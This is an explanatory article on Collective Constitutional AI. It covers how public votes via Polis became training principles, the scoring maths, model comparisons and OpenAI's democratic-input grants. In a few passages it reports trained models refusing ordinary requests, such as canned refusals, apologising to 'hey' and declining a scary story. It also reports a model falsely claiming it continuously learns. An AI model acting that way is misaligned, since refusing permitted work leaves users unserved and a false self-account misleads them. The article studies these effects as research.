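# Collective Constitutional AI and public input into the principles used to train AI models

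## Written principles, online voting and the question of whose values to use (2022 to mid-2023)

Collective Constitutional AI is a way of training a language model on principles proposed and voted on by members of the public rather than written by the developer's staff. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried it in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, in partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In the same year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid ten outside teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Anthropic's experiment combined an existing training method, which uses aims written in plain sentences, with an existing online voting tool for finding agreement between people who otherwise disagree.

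### How principles enter a model's training

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including an abusive one, but it has no settled way of answering a question. Further training, called post-training, shapes what the model helps with as an assistant, what it refuses and what tone it uses.

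By 2022 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses tens of thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Values enter through the markers' choices and the instructions they follow, and are hard to see afterwards. Anthropic's earlier assistant often met sensitive questions with a canned refusal. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) thought this was probably because they had told crowdworkers simply to pick the more harmless answer, a standard that favours flat refusals.

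Their paper introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human ratings of harmlessness with a short list of written principles, called the constitution. The method has two stages. To illustrate both, suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's messages without the flatmate noticing.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, so it recommends a hidden monitoring app. The model then receives a pre-written request to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that reading someone's messages in secret invades their privacy and may break the law. After another request to rewrite the answer accordingly, it declines, gives the reason and suggests talking to the flatmate. The critique and revision can be repeated using another principle, drawn at random from a set of 16. Bai and colleagues collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers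 had written 42,496 of the prompts to bait a model into harmful replies, and a language model had generated the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision still removed most of the harmful content. Large models did nearly as well when asked to revise without a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

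In the second stage, the newly trained model produces two answers to the flatmate prompt. Suppose one only calls the user a stalker, while the other declines politely and explains why. A separate feedback model receives the prompt, both answers and one principle, again drawn at random from a set of 16. If the principle favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, as one of the published principles does, the feedback model might give the polite answer a probability of 0.9. That probability becomes a training example for the preference model, which learns from many such examples to score polite explanations above accusations. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

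Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human feedback, and the new models were almost never evasive. Too much training made them harsh or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the researchers reworded the principles to discourage accusatory answers, the behaviour seemed to improve, though they did not measure this. A constitution is worth arguing over because editing a sentence in it can change the assistant's manner. Adding more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

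The 2022 constitution guided only part of the training. People still judged helpfulness, making 135,296 comparisons, and the preference model learned from both these comparisons and the AI's choices.

### Anthropic's constitution and the question of authorship

Bai and colleagues had chosen their principles for research, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way. They wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles. They also argued that a developer cannot avoid choosing principles for a system it deploys, even if those principles stay hidden.

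In May 2023 Anthropic published the constitution it was using for Claude. It had 58 principles, according to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's later post about the public experiment. The Decoder reported that its sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. Some principles were meant to make the model consider non-Western perspectives. Others came from trial and error. When the model became too judgmental, for example, Anthropic added a rule against it. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document written for Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported.

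Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the choice of sources to VentureBeat. He said the UN declaration enjoys broad agreement and came out of a participatory process, while digital platforms' terms of service covered more contemporary problems. This is only a partial defence. Apple's customers did not draft its terms of service, and even with the UN declaration, Anthropic's researchers decided which articles to use and how to turn a statement about human rights into a test for comparing two chatbot answers. Kaplan acknowledged that researchers at Anthropic had collected and chosen the principles, and said he did not think a private company should have the last word on the values that guide AI. The company was looking for more democratic ways to write the list.

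The case for doing so is partly moral and partly practical. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the public experiment, cites evidence that language models express the values of a limited slice of society. It also takes up the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so searching for the one true theory to build into machines will not settle the matter. Gabriel argues that people may still accept principles that came out of a fair procedure, one that gave no party an arbitrary advantage. A vote that gives every participant an equal say could be such a procedure, although somebody must still decide who gets to take part.

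According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, written principles are easier to oversee democratically than traditional training methods. A member of the public can read a principle and object to it, which nobody can usefully do with 100,000 preference labels. But even when the public writes the principles, the developer still picks the training prompts, decides how much weight harmlessness gets against helpfulness, and supplies the model that interprets each principle.

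### The Collective Intelligence Project and its June 2023 pilot

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project in early 2023. Its founding paper describes a "transformative technology trilemma", in which societies give up safety for progress, participation for safety, or progress for participation. To avoid these trade-offs, the project proposed research into new forms of collective decision-making.

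The Collective Intelligence Project worked mainly through alignment assemblies, which Democracy Technologies dates to February 2023. An assembly brings ordinary people together, usually online, to discuss what they want and fear from AI, and directs the results to an organisation that can act on them. The project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* announced pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic for June and September. Other assemblies that year had Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons as partners, according to the project's *Alignment Assemblies*.

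The organisers of the June pilot with OpenAI set out to learn which harms from language models the American public wanted measured, so that researchers could build tests for them. They asked 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, to complete a sentence about what they would want to ensure so that AI is safe for the public. At an event that Andresen (2023) wrote up for OpenAI in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Siddarth explained that asking people outright to design tests would not have worked. Over two weeks the participants used All Our Ideas, a tool that shows two statements side by side and lets users pick the better one. Each statement's score depends on how often it wins.

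The top-ranked statement warned against relying too heavily on technology that people do not understand, and the second called for sufficient regulation. The last of the 136 called for dropping regulation and letting AI "run wild". The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, and those about oversight, public understanding and governance scored higher on average than any specific risk (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). Misuse ranked highest among the risks. Six participants later met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. One of them compared her daily use of ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to remember routes.

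These rankings depend on which statements people could vote on. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, though all of the top five were among the 44 that participants wrote. Moderators also removed statements that the organisers could not act on, including the view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so people who wanted the technology stopped could not vote for that.

OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending the roundtable and responding to the report. In its response, OpenAI accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it already had under way, including the ten grants. It did not name any model, test or policy that it would change because of the results.

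### How Polis looks for agreement

All Our Ideas produces a single ranking, which can hide a minority's strong objections to a statement that a large majority likes. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose a different tool, Polis, for the vote on a chatbot's principles. Anthropic had already worked with Polis's developers on *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), a study of what language models could add to the tool.

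Polis is open-source software that has been in development since 2012. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They cannot reply to one another, which makes it harder to drag a discussion off topic. The software picks the next statement each person sees partly at random, favouring statements that are new, have drawn agreement or help to tell participants apart.

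Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software puts votes in a table, the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It also drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

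Principal components analysis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the direction along which participants differ most, and the second captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. People who voted alike land close together. A method called k-means divides the map into opinion groups. It places several centre points, assigns everyone to the nearest, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats until the groups settle. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that separates people most cleanly, so it always returns at least two groups, however much the participants agree.

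One example is a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 of them and 98 statements remained after filtering. The software found one group in favour of Uber and one against, but both supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this agreement, because people agreed or divided on the same topic depending on the wording. The two directions of the software's map captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes, so people in the same group could still differ considerably.

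To find statements with support on all sides, Polis calculates a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees:

P(agree) = (1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, and they keep a handful of early votes from producing a certainty. A pass adds to the total but not to the agreement, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagree vote does. The score multiplies the groups' estimates together:

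GAC = P(agree) in group 1 × P(agree) in group 2 × … for every group

The result lies between 0 and 1. Take groups of equal size, large enough for the extra 1 and 2 to make no visible difference:

| Agreement in each group | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|
| 86%, 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 100%, 72% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 86%, 86%, 86% | 86% | 0.64 |
| 86%, 86%, 86%, 86% | 86% | 0.55 |
| 86%, 86%, 86%, 86%, 86% | 86% | 0.47 |

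The first two statements tie in an ordinary vote count, but GAC scores the evenly supported one slightly higher. With two equal groups, the score is the square of the average agreement minus the square of each group's distance from that average. Here the distance is 14 percentage points, which lowers the score by 0.14², or about 0.02. Small disagreements between groups therefore barely affect the score, but large ones lower it sharply, and a statement that nobody in one group accepts scores close to zero.

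The penalty also doesn't depend on group size. If 95% of a 900-person group and 40% of a 100-person group agree, overall support is 89.5% but the score is 0.38. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against the tyranny of the majority, but it also gives a near-veto to any group that exists only because a clustering algorithm defined it.

The score drops in the lower rows of the table only because each additional group multiplies it by another 0.86, even though every group supports the statement equally. With a cut-off of 0.7, the same statement would pass if the software found two groups and fail if it found three.

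## The Anthropic experiment: from 1,002 people's votes to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Every step in turning the votes into principles required a choice, and Huang and colleagues documented most of these choices in their paper.

### Recruiting participants and collecting statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In pilots without this screening, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not distort the sample much, because 58% of Americans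 had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

The organisers started the vote with 21 seed statements because people in the pilots had struggled without examples. They adapted seven from Anthropic's constitution and made others deliberately contentious, including one that AI should put marginalised communities first and another that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

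The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and 275 statements remained. Many of the rejected statements were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. Moderators also rejected statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. According to Anthropic's October 2023 announcement, they removed a statement that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. Participants could therefore vote on how the chatbot should answer, but not on who should have access to it. Where possible, moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

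### From votes to principles

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Most statements drew agreement from both groups. The median group-aware consensus (GAC) score was 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

No particular score shows that a statement has enough support, so the researchers based the cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They feared that the training method, which they had not modified, might fail with a constitution of a very different length. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the public's statements from the highest score down until they also had 95. The resulting cut-off was a GAC of 0.723, which with two groups required about 85% agreement in each if support was even.

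There were too few votes to reliably separate statements close to the cut-off. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance can easily move a score by 0.05, about twice the distance between the cut-off and the median, so luck probably decided whether some statements were included.

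A statement needed more than majority support, because the smaller group could block one that most participants liked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nonetheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The blocked statements included two of the organisers' own seed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Proposals that failed because few participants supported them included "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and a call not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Selecting for consensus produces a constitution that few people would reject, but it gives a model no guidance on the questions that divided the participants.

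One example shows the remaining steps. One submission asked for AI to be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", another asked for it to be accessible to them, and a third asked for it to be understanding of them. Three researchers looked for duplicates independently, settled their differences by discussion and merged these submissions into one statement. They then reworded it as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", which directed the feedback model to pick whichever answer was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The model drew its principles at random, so it would have used this one in about one comparison in 75.

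Merging duplicate statements gave an idea submitted by several people the same weight as an idea from one person. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice. Anthropic did not merge duplicates in its own constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times and 19 of the 58 principles mention harm in some form, compared with 5 of the public's 75. This repetition is part of the reason the Standard model received more instruction on harm.

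Rewording could also change what a statement meant. Participants voted for a ban on sexual harassment that used the word "never", but it became a preference for the answer "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The feedback model must therefore choose one of two answers even when both break the original rule.

### How the two constitutions differ

The researchers compared the lists by hand and found that about half of the concepts overlapped. Both lists appear in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The public asked more often for balanced, objective information and for answers that are easy to understand. More than half of the public's principles name a quality to encourage, such as being friendly or creative, while Anthropic's more often name something to avoid. Some of Anthropic's principles have no close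 match in the public's list, including one against offering medical advice and one favouring answers fit to share with children.

The published lists suggest that the seed statements influenced the public constitution more than Huang and colleagues think. They call the constitution largely "self-generated" and consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference. But nine of its 75 principles contain a seed statement, either alone or merged with participants' submissions, and five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. The announcement cites a principle on human rights and equal treatment as an example of the public's agreement with Anthropic, although the organisers had adapted it from Anthropic's list. Participants did agree with that principle, since they voted for it, but part of the 50% overlap comes from ideas that Anthropic showed them.

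### Training and testing the two models

To save time and computing power, Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, then its small commercial model. The Public model used the public's constitution and the Standard model used Anthropic's. Everything else was identical, including the text they first learned from, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the prompts, so any consistent difference between the models should come from their constitutions.

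The first attempts produced what Anthropic called "annoying models". Such a model might respond to "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful earlier responses. The training had rewarded harmless answers much more than helpful ones, so the researchers lowered the weight on harmlessness until human evaluators judged the balance to be better.

Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, which made them easier to compare, but later called this "likely a mistake" because its prompt collection did not suit every public principle. For example, a request for help with a burglary gives the feedback model little chance to apply a principle about accessibility for disabled people. The experiment may therefore understate how much a public constitution can change a model.

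The researchers tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and arithmetic with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also asked human raters to chat with two models at once and choose the better response at each turn, collecting 500 comparisons per pair of models. They converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating method from chess. They set the released Claude Instant 1.2 at zero as a reference, though its product features made it less comparable.

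| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The new constitution did not damage the model's knowledge or arithmetic, and raters found the two models about equally helpful. They preferred the Standard model on harmlessness by 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this result only just statistically significant.

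The paper labels this result inconsistently. Its table labels the score "harmfulness", which would make the Public model the safer one. The text calls it harmlessness, then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. Raters were choosing the more harmless response, so the Standard model's higher score most likely means they found it more harmless. The October 2023 announcement had reported no significant difference, and in a December 2023 memo Anthropic told policymakers that people found the models equally harmless. The gap is small enough for "roughly equal" to be fair, but it is the only difference that raters detected between the two models.

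The Public model's best result was on BBQ, a test of social bias. In BBQ, the model is given a question about a situation without enough information to answer it, and is scored on whether it relies on a stereotype. The Public model scored as less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, which include age, religion and nationality, and less biased than Claude Instant on six. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small. The largest reductions in bias were for disability and physical appearance.

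Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. That is plausible, but no public principle mentions physical appearance. The correct answer to an underspecified question is that nobody can tell, so a model that declines to answer more readily will also look less biased. The Public model did decline more often on OpinionQA, another test, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of real Americans. Its answers matched every political group's, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the Standard model's. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

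The model trained on the American public's constitution sounded less like Americans. The researchers think this happened because the public wanted it to be impartial, which made it less willing to give opinions on politics. If so, the model was doing roughly what people had asked. The rules people want for a chatbot can differ from their own views, and a test of shared opinions cannot measure whether the model follows those rules.

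### What the models said

Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model answered no and described the evidence for the six Apollo landings, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. When asked "Should we legalize murder?", the Public model answered that it could not recommend it because all human life is valuable. The Standard model refused to give suggestions about legalising harmful acts and tried to change the subject.

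In both cases the Public model gave a more useful answer that was no more dangerous. Some of its other answers were worse. For example, it refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the Standard model began one about a girl alone at home. One of the public's principles favours the response that is "least scary", which seems reasonable in general but conflicts with a request for a horror story. Participants voted on short statements without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, so they had little chance to notice this conflict.

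The Public model also produced the false claim that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve" and became smarter with more data. The Standard model gave the correct answer, that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers trace the false claim to a public principle favouring signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement", even though several other principles call for truthfulness. They had included every principle independently, with no rule for resolving conflicts, and left the trade-offs to the model.

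### Whether the model follows its constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project called the experiment a success, and Huang and colleagues concluded that public participation can "meaningfully impact model behavior". The controlled comparison supports that conclusion, but it does not establish that the Public model did what the public asked, because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody measured how closely either model followed its principles.

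The researchers offer some indirect evidence. When they presented the models with principles found only in the public constitution, the Public model tended to agree and the Standard model tended not to. Their main example is a principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. The Public model agreed that accuracy should be a priority, but then argued against the principle by warning that withholding information because of low confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange". This principle had also begun as one of the organisers' seed statements. Even sincere-sounding agreement would not show how a model acts when a user asks for something else.

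In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model followed each principle it was trained on. They trained a small open model, based on Meta's Llama 3, on Anthropic's 58 principles. Another copy of Llama then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with those the model gave before this training, judging by one principle at a time. The trained model's answers won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 34% on respecting human rights and 25% on putting humanity first. Across all the principles they won 45.5%, slightly less than chance. The model generally did better with specific instructions to avoid something than with broad, positive aims.

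The public's constitution consists mostly of positive aims, many of them broad, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", so it may be harder to train on than Anthropic's. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a simpler training method and a small model as the judge, so their figures may not apply to Claude. They also found that positively worded principles matched people's choices between answers better than negatively worded ones, which suggests that the wording that best captures what people want could be the hardest for a model to learn.

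### Reasons, discussion and people outside the sample

Participants in the Anthropic experiment voted but could not discuss their reasons with each other. Two people might support "be objective" while one wants the chatbot to report scientific consensus and the other wants equal time for both sides. Their votes would be recorded as agreement, and the feedback model would have to pick an interpretation.

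Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, tried to recover some of these reasons. They used existing data in which people explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another, along with people's general descriptions of how AI should behave. A language model converted this material into candidate principles, software grouped similar ones, and the researchers kept ten. They compared this constitution with another ten-principle constitution inferred only from people's choices. Of 51 participants, 41 preferred the constitution based on reasons and values. It covered bias and false information, while the other dealt mainly with style.

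The models trained on the two constitutions scored nearly the same on MMLU and BBQ. But when the researchers themselves read the models' answers to 100 hostile prompts, they found harmful suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on reasons and values, and in 37% from the other. Bell and colleagues stress that their constitutions are only candidates, because the people whose words went into them never approved the result. Their method also does not let people argue or change their minds. The Anthropic experiment came closer to getting approval, since its participants at least voted on individual statements.

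They also found that 50 other participants, who rated the principles one by one, had no clear preference between the two sets, despite the strong preference for one constitution as a whole. People may judge a complete constitution differently from its parts. This raises a problem for a vote like Anthropic's, in which participants voted only on separate statements and never on the finished list of 75, where they might have noticed gaps or conflicts.

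Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a small American sample cannot represent all chatbot users. A seed statement that AI should respect non-Western perspectives, adapted from Anthropic's constitution, did not make it into the public constitution, although Anthropic's list has four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Replacing a company's choices with one country's vote can remove protections for people who had no vote. The paper also doesn't show how views varied within the United States, because the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of claiming to speak for particular groups.

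Later work on sampling concerns the people who rate answers during training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for an existing dataset. They used sortition, the lottery method behind citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 that approximated the US population on seven traits, including religion, education and ethnicity. They then trained one model on the panel's ratings and another on everyone's.

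OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the models against the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment, writing 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and ranking the models' answers. The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone's ratings 61.8% of the time, although it was trained on only a tenth as many comparisons. This suggests that the choice of raters matters, at least when an AI judges the answers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of nationality, because only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States. The panel's model even beat a model trained on ratings from a separate group of 230 people chosen to represent Americans 57.6% of the time.

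## OpenAI's ten grants for democratic processes (May 2023 to January 2024)

In May 2023, five months before Anthropic announced its experiment, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and test a democratic way of deciding how AI systems should behave. The grants funded a much wider range of methods than the single voting method Anthropic used, but they left for later the model training that Anthropic's experiment included.

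### The terms and the ten teams

OpenAI's call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered eight sample questions, including when an assistant may give medical advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and what sort of person an image generator should depict when asked for "a CEO". OpenAI kept to questions about model behaviour because it could test the answers by changing a model and comparing the two versions. It acknowledged that the public might also want a say in who benefits from AI, but left such questions for later.

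Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code. OpenAI planned to pick the teams in mid-July, leaving them about three months. The results would not bind the company, "at least for now", and OpenAI wrote that the specific answers mattered less than better processes for reaching them. Non-binding results fit poorly with the call's definition of a democratic process, in which a representative group discusses a question and then decides it. Moats and Ganguly (2024) report in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox called such exercises merely "market research" when nothing is at stake.

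OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten. OpenAI later put links to all ten teams' code and reports in one public repository.

| Project | Team | What it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Judging example questions to supplement general principles |
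| Collective Dialogues | Remesh | Drafting policies from large online discussions |
| Deliberation at Scale | Dembrane (then Common Ground) | Small video discussions with an AI moderator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Meaning Alignment Institute | Interviewing people about their values |
| Aligned | Energize AI | Rating guidelines by support across opposing groups |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard | Condensing many opinions into a few statements |
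| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois | Comparing voting methods among underserved groups |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler, a Philippine news site | Focus groups with AI and human moderators |
| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | Paying African artists whose work trains AI |
| Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House | Mapping opinions to start face-to-face talks |

Moats and Ganguly, who interviewed or emailed members of six teams, found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis. They blame OpenAI's call, which required methods that work at scale and sketched a hypothetical system modelled on Polis. One team told them that OpenAI preferred statements of what an AI should or should not do. Even so, the teams produced quite different outputs, some of which would be much easier to train a model on than others.

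### Policy clauses from Collective Dialogues

Remesh, a company whose software runs large text discussions, led the project whose output looks most like a constitution. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) presents the project's guidelines for how an assistant should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks to produce and cost about $10,000 in recruitment.

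First, 250 to 300 Americans read background material, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes. The researchers then looked for answers with high "bridging agreement", meaning high support even in the demographic group that liked the answer least. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned these answers into draft clauses. The researchers chose which clauses to keep, experts edited them, and a second group of similar size commented. Finally, 1,000 new participants voted on the finished policy.

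Unlike Polis's group-aware consensus (GAC) score, bridging agreement does not fall just because there are more groups, but it protects only the groups that researchers thought to define.

Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. Each set had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. At a September event for the grant recipients, recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team admitted that it might have picked an uncontentious subject for an early run. It ran the vaccine dialogue to find out, and the agreement held. However, people can support the same vaccine policy while disagreeing about vaccines. For example, one clause tells the assistant to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when they conflict, which a doctor and a vaccine sceptic could both support for different reasons.

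A developer could use these clauses as principles in Constitutional AI, but would first have to make them more precise. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process leaves definitions and edge cases unsettled. For example, one clause forbids the assistant to suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging them to call the emergency services. Somebody would have to decide what the assistant tells a user with terminal cancer who asks how long people with that diagnosis usually live. The developer would also need training prompts for which each clause changes the assistant's response, which Anthropic's experiment lacked.

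### Values cards and the moral graph

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team thought that voting on short statements collects the wrong kind of input. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out that the statements in Anthropic's experiment mixed policies, goals and vague wishes, such as "The AI should be fun". Lowe did most of his work on the project while employed at OpenAI.

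The researchers define a value as a criterion that people use to make a choice and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what the answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a values card with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion was whether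 the girl could make her own choice without anyone else's agenda, and another's was whether she could find someone with more life experience to talk to.

To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another in a particular situation. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the software drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which the researchers call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. It gives a value more weight if the values pointing to it also rank highly. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgments.

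The researchers hoped this would give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who had considered an abortion or had one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. The result is encouraging but based on a small sample, since the value came up in 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13.

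About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, and participants rated the process above two Polis votes that the team ran for comparison, one of which repeated Anthropic's. But GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway people. Participants also endorsed values collected for other questions as often as those collected for their own, about 38% of the time in each case. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply to new situations, but it could equally mean that the cards are more general than intended.

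Training on a moral graph takes more work than training on a list of principles. At each turn of a conversation, the system must identify the situation, such as advising someone in distress, and look up the highest-ranked value for it. People or a feedback model can then rate answers against that value, and the developer can use the ratings to train the assistant in the usual way. Klingefjord and colleagues described this procedure but left it for future work. They also note that the best value for a human adviser may not be the best for a chatbot.

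### Five statements with a guarantee

In *Generative Social Choice*, the Harvard team (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) set out to condense a large number of written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, instead of seeking a single position for everyone. They tested the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

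Their standard of fairness is easiest to see with 100 people and five statements. The method assigns each person to one statement, with 20 people to each. The slate is unfair if some group of at least 20 people could have united behind a missing statement that all of them would have rated higher than a level their own statements fail to reach. More exactly, let u<sub>i</sub>(α) be person i's rating of statement α, and let ω(i) be the statement assigned to that person. With n people and k statements, the slate fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people, a statement α and a rating θ such that

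u<sub>i</sub>(α) ≥ θ and u<sub>i</sub>(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S.

A slate fails the test if, for example, 20 people would all give the top rating of 4 to "chatbots should never personalise", but none of them gives more than 3 to their assigned statement. The test covers every possible statement, including those no participant thought of.

The method builds the slate one statement at a time. A language model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest are assigned to it and drop out, and the model writes the next statement for the remaining 80. This process cannot leave a neglected group of 20. If such a group existed, all its members would still be present at the start of the first round in which one of them dropped out, so the model could have written their preferred statement. At least 20 people must therefore have rated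 the statement it did write θ or higher, including everyone who dropped out in that round. One of those people belonged to the group, so the group was not neglected.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy*, a review from 2025, describes this as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

The claim in the review *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) holds for the algorithm, but the proof assumes a model that predicts every rating correctly and always writes the best possible statement. GPT-4's predictions were usually within one step of the real rating on a five-point scale, and the researchers had no way to measure how close its statements came to the best possible.

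They therefore checked the result with people. They built the slate from the opinions of 100 Americans and showed it to 100 others. Of the second group, 75 said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about false information. Proportionality requires this repetition because 72 of the first 100 people had raised privacy or control unprompted, and it does not entitle a view held by fewer than a fifth of participants to a statement.

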